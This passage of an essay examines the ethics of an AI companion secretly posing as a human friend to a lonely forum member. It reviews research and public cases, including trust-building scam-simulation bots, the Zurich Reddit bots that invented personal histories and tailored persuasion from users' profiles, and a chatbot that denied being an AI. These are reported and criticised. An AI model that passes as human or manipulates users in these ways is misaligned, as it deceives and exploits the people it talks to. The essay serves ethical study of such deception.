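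At the end of the week, the volunteers filled in three standard questionnaires about each partner, still believing that both were human. They trusted the AI more. If people trusted the two equally, a gap this large would turn up by chance about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest on emotional trust, such as whether they could confide in the partner, and on how connected they felt. On reliability it was smaller and could have been chance (p = 0.076). One of the reliability items asked whether the partner would be there if the two arranged to meet, which Jairam, the AI, could not have done.

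The volunteers also sent the AI between 70 and 80 percent of all their messages. When the two partners asked them to install an app, 46 percent (10 of 22) did it for the AI and 18 percent (4 of 22) for the human.

These numbers call for caution because the volunteers came from one university and its networks, and ten of the 32 who enrolled left before the end, because of the time it took or a lack of interest. Everyone was told to chat daily, so the study can't show whether they would have kept writing by choice, as Ruth did. The partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so installing an app may have felt like one more task. The human partners recommended a different app than the program did and gave a different excuse. They were also university staff who chatted as part of their normal work, while the program started a new conversation whenever the old one lapsed, so the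 volunteers may have been comparing an attentive correspondent with a distracted one. Even then, the result matters for Ruth, because Daniel's attentiveness is much of what she likes about him.

### What the volunteers said afterwards

After the volunteers rated their partners, a message told them that one of the two had been an AI designed to build trust. It explained that the research was about scams that had cost people in the United States more than $4 billion. The volunteers then rated how strongly they agreed that they were surprised and that knowing would have changed their responses. Gressel and colleagues published both questions but not the answers.

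That is a pity, because the second question is close to asking whether Ruth would still have written to Daniel if she had known he was an AI. It is not quite the same, since someone who would have written differently to an AI might still have written. The answers would also have been hard to interpret, because the volunteers learned in one message that a partner was an AI and that they had been practice targets for a fraud, and they could have objected to either.

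The volunteers guessed which partner was the AI before being told, and 20 of the 22 were right. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that we saw something coming once we know it happened. During the week, a few volunteers had wondered about their partner, usually because the partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that the partner was human. When the program forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, it apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted that.

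Hindsight may not be the whole explanation. The volunteers had two partners to choose between, and one had been far more attentive than the other all week. They may have noticed the difference at the time without any reason to think it meant something. Ruth has no one to compare Daniel with, but she has eight months of messages to reread. If she is like the volunteers, she will find plenty of clues there and may wonder how she missed them.

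After the reveal, one volunteer wrote that they had really enjoyed talking to Jairam. The volunteer had once asked him whether he was using AI to answer, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. The comment ends, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." It is the closest thing in the research literature to a statement from Ruth. It seems to express surprise and perhaps some loss, with no obvious anger, but it is only one comment, and the researchers chose it.

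Other volunteers described the AI as pleasant company, a good listener and "almost addictive." In the published questionnaire, the prompts for such remarks come only after the AI is named, so these volunteers probably knew they were praising an AI. At least a few seem to have still been fond of their partner when they filled in the form. Gressel and colleagues report that nobody became distressed during the study, though their safeguards mostly monitored messages sent before people knew. Volunteers could also have their data deleted, but the researchers don't report whether anyone did.

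### The same words under two labels

Larger studies have looked at the label effect, the change in how people rate the same messages depending on whether they think an AI or a human wrote them. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 492 university students. Each student took turns answering eight questions with a partner of the same gender. Some students got small talk, and others got deep talk, with questions about their most treasured memory or what they value in a friendship.

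The partners' answers had been written in advance. Six students wrote some of them in a laboratory, and PaLM 2, a Google language model that was already outdated when the results were published, wrote the rest for six invented students. A fake waiting room and random delays made the exchange seem live. At the end, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine drawings of two circles, which ranged from barely touching to almost completely overlapping.

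In the first experiment, all participants believed their partner was human. After deep talk, average closeness was 4.48 for those who had read the AI's answers and 3.85 for those who had read a real student's. After small talk, the real students scored higher, 4.33 to 3.82, but that gap could have been chance. The AI's answers to the deep questions contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. PaLM 2 had no personal memories, so it had made up all of these disclosures. If Daniel created more closeness than a shy human gardener would have, he may well have done it by inventing disclosures too.

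In the second experiment, some participants heard that their partner was a human and others that it was an AI. In each group, about half read the AI's answers and half read the students'. Average closeness was 4.17 under the human label and 3.72 under the AI label. People also wrote slightly less when they thought they were writing to an AI, about 182 words against 198. The label had a real but small effect, accounting for around 1.5 percent of the variation in closeness. People who thought their partner was an AI still felt about one point closer to it by the end than at the beginning.

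The title of the paper adds that the AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human." The published averages imply that under the AI label people felt about equally close, at roughly 3.7, whoever had written the answers. Labelling the AI's answers honestly therefore lowered closeness by about three-quarters of a point, while falsely labelling the students' answers as AI lowered it very little. This comparison matters most for Ruth, because Daniel's messages come from an AI. But the difference in the label's effect between the two authors wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.155), so it is only a hint.

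Studies in which people describe a problem and get a sympathetic reply have found similar results. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave participants a reply written by either a human or an AI, and also varied whether it was labeled as human or AI. According to the summary in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), the AI's replies did better on every measure, including how accurate they were and how connected people felt to the author. But people rated a reply lower if it was labeled as AI-written.

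The two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that when the labels were truthful, people felt equally heard by the AI and the human stranger, at least after one reply.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote all the replies, but they were labelled as written by either a human or an AI. People who thought a human had written the replies found them more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. This was true for short and long replies, quick and slow ones, and several language models.

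In their studies, the label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which are presumably the ones Ruth values most. So if the owner told her the truth, she might value Daniel's sympathy about the move less but his pruning advice just as much. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* fits this pattern. People found the same advice more empathic and more reliable when it was labeled "human" than when it was labeled "AI", but no easier to understand.

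The other finding is that people who suspected an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply rated it as less empathic, even though nobody had told them this. Ruth might therefore lose something before she learns the truth, when she first wonders about Daniel. But this is only a correlation, and people may also become suspicious of a reply because it seemed unempathic.

In the medical study of about 1,050 participants, people rated advice labelled "human" as more empathetic than advice labelled "AI", with an effect size of 0.27. The average person in the "human" group gave a higher rating than about 61 percent of the "AI" group. Kleinert and colleagues' label effect is about the same size. In the medical study, advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI did no better than advice labelled as the work of an AI alone. An owner who said that Daniel was "partly" a person, because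 someone occasionally checked his messages, might therefore gain very little.

The label effect isn't universal. In the loneliness experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, passing the chatbot off as a human added almost nothing to the benefit. Part of the difference may come from what the studies measured, since someone can feel less lonely after a conversation and still think the other party was less caring than a person would have been.

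### Wanting a human and liking the AI

People's preferences beforehand can also differ from their ratings afterwards. Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. For each one, participants drew a comforting reply from one of two accurately labeled decks of cards, "HUMAN" or "AI." They chose the human deck more often, but when they chose the AI deck, they rated the replies as better and as showing more effort.

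Poor human replies don't fully explain this. Undergraduate assistants wrote the human replies in the first two studies, but the third used replies selected for their quality, some written by trained crisis workers. A fourth study used events from the participants' own lives. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of the field in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, adds that people prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it.

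Shi and colleagues found the opposite preference, with most participants choosing to share an experience with an AI. Those participants were choosing between two live conversations, and many may have worried about what a human stranger would think of them. Wenger and colleagues' participants were choosing a written reply, so nobody would judge them. Ruth is probably closer to Wenger's participants, because she no longer thinks of Daniel as a stranger by the time she confides in him.

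So a person who would have said no to an AI may still like what it writes, even when she knows the source. That makes it hard to predict from Ruth's preferences on the first night how she would feel after a week with a Daniel openly labelled as an AI. But in these experiments everyone who got the AI deck had picked it, and they might have been harder to please if someone had swapped the decks.

### A label is not a discovery

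The label effect is small, but it may not show how much less Ruth would think of Daniel if she knew, or whether their friendship could survive it. USC Marshall, the University of Southern California's business school, makes the effect sound like a measure of such a discovery when it says that people in Yin and colleagues' study felt less heard when they "learned" that a message came from AI.

In a label experiment, researchers compare groups of people who see different labels. Nobody takes comfort from a message they think a person wrote and then learns that a program wrote it. The people who see the AI label have no earlier belief to give up, know of no deception, and have no reason to feel foolish. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, participants who thought they were writing to an AI felt only a little less close to their partner than those who thought they were writing to a person.

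Ruth would have to revise her memory of some 170 evenings and accept that the owner had misled her each time. Her opinion of Daniel could fall much further than a label experiment would suggest. It could also fall less, because by then she would know from experience what his company was worth to her. Even the five-minute chats in Shi and colleagues' study made people more willing to choose an AI. Nobody has measured which of these effects is stronger after months of contact.

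### Koko's support messages

Three public cases are often cited to show how people react to hidden AI, but all are weaker evidence than they first appear. One involves Koko, a free online service where struggling people receive supportive messages from other users. In October 2022, Koko let helpers draft replies with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which they could then edit, send or reject. About 4,000 people received support this way.

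In January 2023 Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter that users had rated messages written with a machine's help significantly higher than purely human ones, and that response times had halved. But once people learned of the machine's role, he wrote, "it didn't work," because "simulated empathy feels weird, empty." By his account, Koko had run something like version B with thousands of people, and the good ratings had collapsed when they learned the truth.

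Morris soon qualified the account. He said in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* that the "people" who learned the truth were himself and his team. According to him, the users had known all along because the sign-up process explained the feature and each assisted message carried a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot." However, Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that users did not appear to have had any advance warning.

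If Morris is right, people rated the messages highly even though they knew an AI had helped, which would suggest that the label did little damage. If he is wrong, the ratings came from people who didn't know, and nobody asked them again afterwards. Either way, the ratings don't show users changing their minds. The remark about simulated empathy describes how the staff felt. Morris said he had begun to recognise the machine's formulaic phrasing and preferred messages that seemed to have more of a human in them. The company stopped the test after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile."

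Many people were angry, but most of them were on Twitter, and presumably few had ever used Koko. They objected that a company had experimented on vulnerable people without clear consent or review by an ethics board. Their anger shows that many onlookers think such experiments are wrong, but it is weak evidence of how it feels to learn that a machine helped write a message that comforted you.

### The hidden bots on Reddit

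The second case also took place on a forum. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Change My View, a section of Reddit where members post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts left more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts claimed a personal history, including one that spoke as a rape survivor and another as a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a second program guessed the other person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts to help tailor the argument to them.

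The researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did, and that no member had said they suspected the accounts were AI. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. Members were furious, and Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment deeply wrong, both morally and legally. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

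The Change My View experiment is the best known example of a community learning that some of its friendly, articulate members were programs. But people go to that forum to argue, and most of them exchanged no more than a few comments with any one account, so they had not lost a friend. Their complaints also went beyond the hidden AI. The experiment broke the forum's rules, nobody had agreed to take part in research, and the invented trauma offended people who had experienced such trauma themselves.

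No one surveyed the members who had talked to the bots, so we don't know whether those who had changed their minds felt worse about the bots than those who only read the announcement. Some may have thought that an argument's quality doesn't depend on who makes it. That reasoning is less plausible for a friendship, which does depend on who the friend is.

### An insurer that concealed its AI

In the third case, an experiment reported in *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 American adults to imagine buying health insurance from a fictional firm that said either that it used AI or that it didn't. In the scenario, they fell ill a few months later, and the insurer paid less than they had expected. They then learned whether the insurer had used AI to calculate their cover, and rated how betrayed they felt on a seven-point scale.

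| What the insurer said | What it did | Sense of betrayal | Likelihood of renewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Used AI | 5.51 | 1.95 |
| Uses AI | Used none | 5.20 | 2.22 |
| Uses AI | Used AI | 5.06 | 2.04 |
| No AI | Used none | 4.37 | 3.06 |

In Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's study, the firm that concealed its AI scored 5.51 and the one that truthfully said it had none scored 4.37. They conclude that hiding AI makes people feel betrayed. But the firm that openly used AI scored 5.06. By that comparison, concealment added less than half a point, and the rest of the gap appeared even when the firm was honest. People were also about as unlikely to renew with the open firm as with the one that had lied.

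The story is a poor model for Ruth in other ways too. Everyone in it had just received bad news about money, which is why even the honest insurer without AI scored above the middle of the scale. Customers may also suspect that an insurer uses AI to pay out less, whereas Ruth has no such reason to resent Daniel. And the participants had only read about the company for a minute or two, so they were predicting how betrayed they would feel. Unlike most of the label studies, though, the experiment measures how people respond when a falsehood is revealed. It suggests that people mind both the lie and the AI, and that they may mind the AI more.

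### Before and after

Sorting these cases by when people gave their answers shows how thin the evidence is for version B.

| Case | What people believed while the AI was at work | How they learned the truth | Reactions on record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | Both partners were human | A message straight after the trust ratings | Some comments and a guess at which partner was the AI |
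| Kleinert and colleagues | Whatever the label said | An e-mail two weeks after the study closed | None reported |
| Koko | Disputed | Disputed | Impressions of the staff |
| Change My View | Commenters were human | A public announcement | Public complaints |
| Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla | An imaginary insurer's claim about its AI | The next screen of the story | Ratings of betrayal |

Kleinert and colleagues' debriefing e-mail is typical. They collected data from March to June 2024, so someone who took part in the first week learned only after more than three months that the student who had shared a treasured memory was invented. By then many participants had probably forgotten the conversation. The ethical purpose of a debriefing is to correct the false belief, and researchers seldom use it to collect more data.

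Even when researchers talk to participants in person, they often do so too early. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that used ten years of one researcher's private messages to pose as that researcher in ten-minute text chats with 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues. The players had to say which of two participants in the chat was their friend, and they chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds, a result that chance could explain. The researchers interviewed the players before debriefing them, so the interviews are about how people recognise their friends. For Ruth's case, it would have been more useful to ask the same people an hour later how it felt to mistake a program for a friend.

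*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) used a better design to study a related question. People talked to an AI adviser that had a hidden incentive and rated its advice for accuracy, bias and helpfulness. Then they learned what the incentive was and rated the advice again. They also said whether the news had changed their opinion of the adviser, and the study measured whether it had changed their trust in AI assistants generally. Because each person answered twice, any change comes from the news, not from a difference between groups.

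That experiment hid what the adviser wanted, whereas Ruth doesn't know that Daniel is an AI, but the same method could easily be used for cases like hers. Gressel and colleagues could have asked their volunteers to fill in the trust questionnaires again ten minutes after the reveal and a month later. The first answers would show the shock, and the later ones whether it lasted. A comparison group whose human partner turned out to have lied about something else, such as his job, would also help separate the effect of learning that a friend is an AI from the effect of learning that a friend has lied.

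Nobody is likely to run such a study for eight months. Gressel and colleagues stopped after seven days, partly because they didn't want participants to become attached to someone the study would then take away, and an ethics board would be right to worry about a longer deception. The longest attachments will form with companions run by operators who never asked a board. Researchers could ask people who chatted on the fake dating apps that Anthropic exposed, but those people were paying by the message and had hoped to meet someone, so their answers would mix the loss of a companion with anger at being cheated.

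## Whether later distress proves an earlier wrong, and whether to tell

Even if researchers questioned people who had just learned that a close friend was an AI, and found most of them badly upset, it would be unclear what their distress showed. A hedonist would count it as a harm that began on the day of the discovery. Someone who thinks the deception was bad from the start would say that these people had only now noticed something bad that had been going on for months. The disagreement matters for Ruth in version A, who never finds out, and for an owner wondering whether to tell her.

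### Nagel's argument about discovery

Nagel objects to the suggestion that betrayal is bad only because people suffer when they learn of it. If nothing bad had happened before the discovery, he argues, it is hard to see what there was to be upset about. In a later wording that Fischer (2009) quotes in *Our Stories*, Nagel says it is natural to think that discovering a betrayal "makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed", and not the other way round. If he is right, Ruth's distress in version B is a response to something bad about the eight months before it, and the same bad thing is present in version A, where she feels no distress.

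Nagel writes about misfortune, and McKeever (2020), in *Why, and to What Extent, Is Sexual Infidelity Wrong?*, applies similar reasoning to wrongs. In her main example, Sarah has sex with a stranger at a conference in Rome, and her partner Chloe never finds out. If infidelity were wrong because of the hurt it causes, only people who hid it badly would do wrong, which McKeever finds strange. Appealing to the risk of hurt doesn't help, because cheating would then be fine for anyone who could ensure they were never caught. She concludes that hurt is evidence of a wrong, not the wrong itself.

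A hedonist has a better reply than Nagel allows, because distress at a discovery is often about the future. Someone who discovers an affair learns that the marriage may end, and Ruth learns that nobody would fetch her from the hospital and that the owner has her letters. Grief can also be reasonable when nobody has done anything wrong, and some of what Ruth feels may be grief at losing Daniel. So Nagel's argument works only for distress about the past itself. If Ruth minds in June that no friend was there in March, when nothing about March can affect her any more, the hedonist has trouble making sense of her feeling. Many people mind such things, but a hedonist can say that they are mistaken.

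Nagel's argument also assumes that the suffering is reasonable, and some suffering isn't. McKeever describes a possessive boyfriend who is hurt to see his girlfriend talking to a male colleague, though she has done nothing wrong. Other hurt rests on a false belief. Chloe might be devastated because she thinks Sarah no longer loves her, when Sarah does love her and was drunk. McKeever therefore says that something other than the hurt has to justify the hurt. If Ruth is upset because she imagines the owner reading her letters aloud to friends, but the owner never opened them, part of her distress is misplaced. We need to know what she is upset about before we can use her feelings as evidence that she was wronged.

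### Prejudice, embarrassment and hindsight

There are at least three ways to explain Ruth's distress without supposing that anyone wronged her. She may be prejudiced against AI, and recoil from it much as a diner might enjoy a meal and then feel sick on learning that it was horse. She may be embarrassed. Epstein felt like a fool, but so do people who wave back at a stranger who was waving to someone else, and nobody has wronged them. Hindsight may also make her blame herself for missing the clues and remember the evenings as less happy than they were.

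These explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation of the distress | Should be strong when | Should be weak when |
|---|---|---|
| She has discovered a wrong | The owner knew, gained from her mistake or lied when she asked | Nobody knew she had made the mistake |
| Prejudice against AI | Any AI is involved, even a labelled one | A paid employee wrote Daniel's letters from a script |
| Embarrassment | Other people know, or she prides herself on judging character | She hears privately that nearly everyone was fooled |
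| Hindsight | She searches the old letters for clues | She has a diary from the time and trusts it |

The most useful test would be to replace the AI with a scripted employee, such as a student the forum paid to write as Daniel to forty lonely members without caring about any of them. If Ruth would be just as upset about the student, dislike of AI doesn't explain her reaction. Researchers who compared an AI partner with a human partner who had lied could add a third partner, a person following a script.

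Hindsight is also easy to test. Volunteers could rate each conversation the same day, then try to recall their ratings after learning that their companion was an AI. If they remembered lower ratings than they gave, the discovery would have distorted their memory. If they remembered accurately and still said the conversations were worth less than they had thought, they would be revising their judgement.

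Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's insurance experiment partly fits prejudice as an explanation, since people felt betrayed even by the firm that was open about its AI, though they may simply have distrusted an insurer's AI. The word "prejudice" is also easy to use too broadly. If Daniel can't care about Ruth, then minding that he is an AI is partly minding that nobody cared, which is a relevant difference. A dislike unrelated to what Daniel could offer her would be a better candidate for prejudice, and it would presumably fade as people got used to AI.

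Genuine prejudice might not excuse the owner, because on Dougherty's account even an ugly deal-breaker counts. A calm reaction doesn't prove that no wrong was done, either. Ruth might be calm because she forgives easily or has come to expect little from people.

### A chatbot's plans revealed in stages

No one has run the comparisons above, but *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) is relevant to prejudice because its participants already knew that they were talking to an AI. For about a month, 22 adults, mostly in their twenties, chatted with a companion called Day, sending an average of 168 messages each. The consent form had said that Day was a chatbot that mimicked human behaviour, but Day's instructions told it to present itself as human. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day replied that it wasn't an AI.

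The participants didn't know how Day planned its side of the conversation. Before each session, a second model read everything the person had written so far, updated a psychological profile of them and set goals for the next chat. In some weeks Day kept digging into a subject, and in others it got "bored" and moved on, because the researchers had changed its instructions.

At the end, each participant had a 40-minute interview. In the first half, they reread their own conversations and picked out moments that interested them. Then they saw extracts from other people's chats with Day. Finally, the interviewer showed them their profile, Day's stored memories of them, its advice to itself on how to handle them, and its goals.

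All 22 participants saw the month differently after this last stage. Half took a more critical look back at moments when Day had seemed to learn something or take a hint, and three laughed at themselves for having changed their behaviour to suit it. But 16 still gave Day credit for responding to them, and described those moments as meaningful whether or not the learning was real. One woman decided that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation." Another participant was unmoved, saying that you don't need to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use it. A third would rather not have known, because he would keep looking for hooks.

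The evidence is limited. The people who built Day also ran and interpreted the interviews, nobody rated the conversations before and after the reveal, and the participants had been asked to chat as if strangers in a coffee shop might overhear. They knew all along that Day was an AI, so the study can't show how Ruth would feel about losing Daniel as a human friend. It does suggest that, even so, learning about a hidden plan can change how people see past conversations. Ruth would learn at once both that Daniel is an AI and why his owner ran him, and she might mind the owner's reasons more.

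Two smaller findings are also relevant to Ruth's case. Some participants began to suspect that Day's personal touches were patterns as soon as they read other people's chats, before the interviewer had explained anything. Ruth could find out in a similar way if another member showed her a letter from Daniel. Five participants objected to Day's stories about coffee and lunch, even though they knew Day was an AI. One said that these lies made the conversation less absorbing, when they were supposed to make it more so.

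### Whether the truth can change the past

Most of Day's users kept some of what they had valued, and Ruth may wonder whether she can too. On one view, her good evenings stay good. She laughed at Daniel's remark about the hellebores in March, and nothing she learns in June can change that. But she loses the pleasure of looking back on that evening and looking forward to the next one.

On the opposing view, an evening with a friend is good partly because it is part of a friendship. Since there was no friendship, those evenings were never worth as much as she thought. The discovery doesn't lower their value, just as an expert who identifies a forgery doesn't make it one. So the two sides agree that learning the truth in June doesn't change how good the March evenings were, but they disagree about how good those evenings were in the first place.

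On another view, later events can change the value of earlier ones. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), David Velleman compares two lives that each contain ten unhappy years of marriage. In one, the couple divorce and each life improves with somebody new. In the other, the couple learn from their troubles and become happy together. Velleman thinks the second is better because the bad years led to something instead of being wasted. If he is right, the value of Ruth's eight months is not yet settled. They might turn out to be how she got through her first winter in the town, or the time in which she met nobody. The owner's next decision could affect which.

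In *The Moral Rights and Wrongs of Online Dating and Hook-Ups*, Frank and Klincewicz leave a related question open. When someone has concealed a spouse and children throughout a relationship, the deceived partner may conclude that the relationship was invalid and that there had never been a connection, "or, maybe not." The answer need not be the same for every part of a relationship. Ruth's decision to stay in the town, which she reached while writing to Daniel, is as sound as it ever was, and so are the things she managed to put into words about her marriage. But her pleasure at being someone's favourite correspondent depended on a falsehood, so she can't go on feeling it in the same way.

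Ruth may go on picturing Daniel as a man at a kitchen table long after she has accepted that there was no such man. The psychologist Jean Piaget remembered his nanny fighting off a kidnapper when he was small. As an adult he learned that she had made it up, but he could still picture the attack. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) uses the story to illustrate what psychologists call a nonbelieved memory.

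### Tell, stop or continue

Suppose that in the eighth month of version A the owner begins to have doubts. The owner could tell Ruth the truth, have Daniel stop writing without explaining why, or let him carry on. Someone asked on the website AskPhilosophers whether telling a wife about an affair might be as immoral as the affair itself. Pudner (2008) began her reply by saying that the answer depends on which moral system one assumes. What the owner should do also depends on this, though these systems differ less in their advice than one might expect.

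A hedonist has to predict how Ruth will feel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another month of letters gives her 6 units of pleasure, hearing the truth from the owner would cause her 30 units of distress, and each month there is a 10 percent chance that she finds out by accident, which would cause 60. Waiting a month then adds 6 units of pleasure and an average of 3 units of distress, so the owner should wait. The calculation is the same every month, so the owner never tells her. But if the distress of learning the truth also grows by 5 units with each month of attachment, waiting adds 8 units of distress and only 6 of pleasure, and the owner should tell her today. The advice therefore depends on whether learning the truth hurts more the longer it takes, which nobody has measured.

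Richards would ask again whether the deception is necessary. Ruth is less desperate than when she arrived, partly thanks to Daniel, so the case for deceiving her is weaker, and her loneliness may no longer justify it, if it ever did.

Fehige and Wessels's theory counts strongly against stopping quietly. If Daniel vanishes without explanation, Ruth loses the pleasant evenings and keeps the harmful false belief, perhaps for the rest of her life. Letting Daniel continue would at least preserve the evenings. Telling her ends the harm, unless she is one of the people who wouldn't care.

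Korsgaard and Hill would presumably want the owner to tell Ruth, because stopping quietly would be one more decision the owner makes for her. It would probably also require another deception, since Daniel would need a reason to go. Saying he had a new job in Canada would be a lie, and silence would leave Ruth to guess at a reason. Helen Steel went searching for her partner, the undercover officer, when he disappeared. Ruth might reread her last letter, looking for whatever had offended Daniel, or worry that he had died.

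On the consent view, the letters matter most. An owner who stopped Daniel and deleted everything would no longer hold secrets that Ruth meant for someone else. But this would also destroy letters she might want, and she can't decide what should happen to them unless she knows who has them.

On the view that the wrong lies in Ruth having no real friend in Daniel, the owner should tell her so that she knows she still has to look for one. Ending the conversations without explanation would free her evenings, but she would believe that a friend had dropped her, which would not help her make new ones. Ruth would want an explanation from Daniel, but the owner can't speak as him without continuing the pretence. This is true even of a farewell letter in which Daniel confesses, though that might be the most moving way to tell her.

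How much the owner has to put right also depends on the relationship. According to a philosopher on AskPhilosophers, there is no great urgency about tracking down a stranger you told a tall story to on a train. The reason to correct a lie is much stronger if you told it to someone you hope to spend your life with, since they would be committing themselves partly on the basis of the lie, although the confession will hurt them more. Ruth barely knows the owner, so the two resemble strangers on a train. But she is still arranging her evenings around the lie, so the reason for correcting it urgently applies to her too.

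Ending the contact wouldn't necessarily end the duty to tell. Another philosopher on AskPhilosophers suggests that if partners had an understanding that each would disclose any infidelity, this is a good reason to disclose it even as the relationship ends or afterwards. Ruth and the owner had no such agreement, but she joined a forum on the ordinary understanding that its members were people. If the owner owed her a correction when that stopped being true, the owner still owes it after Daniel has gone.

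### Whether confessing is selfish

The main objection to telling Ruth is that the owner would feel better and she would feel worse. People raise the same objection to confessing old affairs. *The other side of marital betrayal*, a column in The Irish Times, returns to the case of Tony Wakeford, who confessed to an affair when he was in hospital and believed he was dying. The columnist had suggested that an unprompted confession of a long-finished affair may be more about easing one's conscience than about principle, and may destroy a partner's happiness while achieving little else. A reader replied that confession could be an act of love because it leaves the betrayed partner free to stay or go.

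The columnist's argument is stronger for a finished affair than for Daniel. When an affair is long over, a wife who never hears of it may have nothing left to decide. But Ruth still writes most evenings, and still confides. The argument would be stronger if Daniel had stopped five years ago and the owner had deleted the letters.

It also assumes that the deceiver gains from confessing. The owner may feel some relief, but would probably lose Ruth, one of the forum's most faithful visitors, and perhaps others if she tells them. In California, the confession might even help her sue. Keeping quiet is more comfortable for the owner, who therefore has a reason to find the argument that "it would be cruel to tell her" convincing.

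If Nagel is right, the objection also misplaces the blame for Ruth's pain. The owner set up the deception that makes the news painful, and the person who tells her only reports it. But the pain is just as great whoever caused it, and someone who cares about Ruth has to take it into account. The pain would be a reason to tell her gently, or to wait until she is out of hospital, where she is being treated for a broken wrist. It is hard to see how it could be a reason never to tell her, unless she is so fragile that the truth would do lasting damage.

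Silence might still be right in some cases. Hill's dying man has no decisions left that the truth could affect. If Ruth were in her last week of life and Daniel's messages comforted her, most people would probably let them continue, including many who think the owner should never have started them.

### Lessons from debriefing

Psychologists who deceive research participants have long had to tell them so afterward, and they disagree about what this achieves. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* (Um, 2024) lists four purposes that others have proposed for a debriefing: to remove false beliefs, to ease distress, to justify the deception to the participants, and to let them withdraw their data. For Ruth, these correspond to learning what Daniel is, getting help if she is upset, hearing why the owner deceived her, and getting her letters deleted.

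Debriefing is fairly good at removing false beliefs. Greene and colleagues gave 123 adults a false story, supposedly from a relative, about getting lost in a shopping centre at the age of five. Many came to believe or even remember it, and a full explanation removed most of those beliefs and memories. Debriefing doesn't work for everyone, though. In an earlier experiment they describe, about a quarter of the participants who had the most suggestive interviews still accepted or remembered a false event a year later. Owners therefore can't assume that one message will be enough to correct a false belief.

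Feelings are harder to reverse. Miketta and Friese (2024), in *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, had students play a four-minute online game of catch with two players who were really a program. Some students got a fair share of the throws, and others got the ball twice and then never again. A debriefing explained that there had been no other players and that nobody had excluded them. The excluded students were in a worse mood than the included ones by about the same margin whether or not they had been debriefed (an effect size of 0.65 for positive mood in both cases). Among the 52 who answered a follow-up, usually about half a day later, the excluded students were still more bothered by the game than the included ones.

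The students who got their fair share of throws are closer to Ruth, because they had a pleasant time with partners who didn't exist. In the first study, their positive mood averaged 2.46 if they had heard the truth and 2.37 if they hadn't. In the second, it averaged 3.26 and 3.17. Learning that their friendly partners were a program doesn't seem to have spoiled their mood. A four-minute game is very different from eight months of letters, and each of these groups had only about 20 people. Still, if being left out by a program hurts even after you know it was one, the comfort of Daniel's letters might also outlast the discovery.

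A survey of 464 students reported in *Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research* is also encouraging. Students who had been deceived in experiments rated their experience more positively than those who had taken part in honest ones. Greene and colleagues mention other studies in which participants accepted that deception was necessary and said they enjoyed taking part. But these people had signed up for an experiment and could see a purpose in it, whereas Ruth had signed up for a forum and was deceived to keep her visiting.

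Debriefing can also do harm unless the researcher takes great care, as Mills (1976) warned in *A Procedure for Explaining Experiments Involving Deception*. According to a discussion at the Online Ethics Center, subjects may be angry when a debriefing "inflicts insight" about themselves that they never wanted. Ruth would learn how lonely she must have been, and that a program had been able to say the right things to her. The American Psychological Association's 1982 principles, reproduced in Athabasca University's *Principle H*, allowed investigators to delay or withhold the truth for humane reasons, but gave them a special responsibility to ensure that no damage followed. An owner who delays would have to watch over Ruth in the same way, and ideally someone who doesn't profit from Daniel would decide how long to wait.

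Um argues that no debriefing, apology or payment can make up for a planned deception, because afterwards the participant can forgive or tolerate it but can no longer decline to take part. He also thinks an apology planned from the start is insincere, since the researcher meant to deceive anyway. *Debriefing and accountability in deceptive research* (2008) takes a more hopeful view of debriefing, in which researchers explain what they did and why, and apologise, as a way of answering to people for the wrong of deceiving them. The two views are compatible, because telling Ruth can't restore the choice she should have had on the first evening but would still let her choose whether to continue.

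An owner who regrets Daniel only in the eighth month also avoids Um's charge of insincerity, as long as the regret is real and the owner ends the pretence. *The Apologetic Stance* describes an apology as owed to the victim and made directly to her, which gives her a reason to resent the wrongdoer less. The owner therefore can't apologise without telling her. They can write to her under their own name, admit what the forum gained, let her keep or delete the letters, and offer to introduce her to another member.
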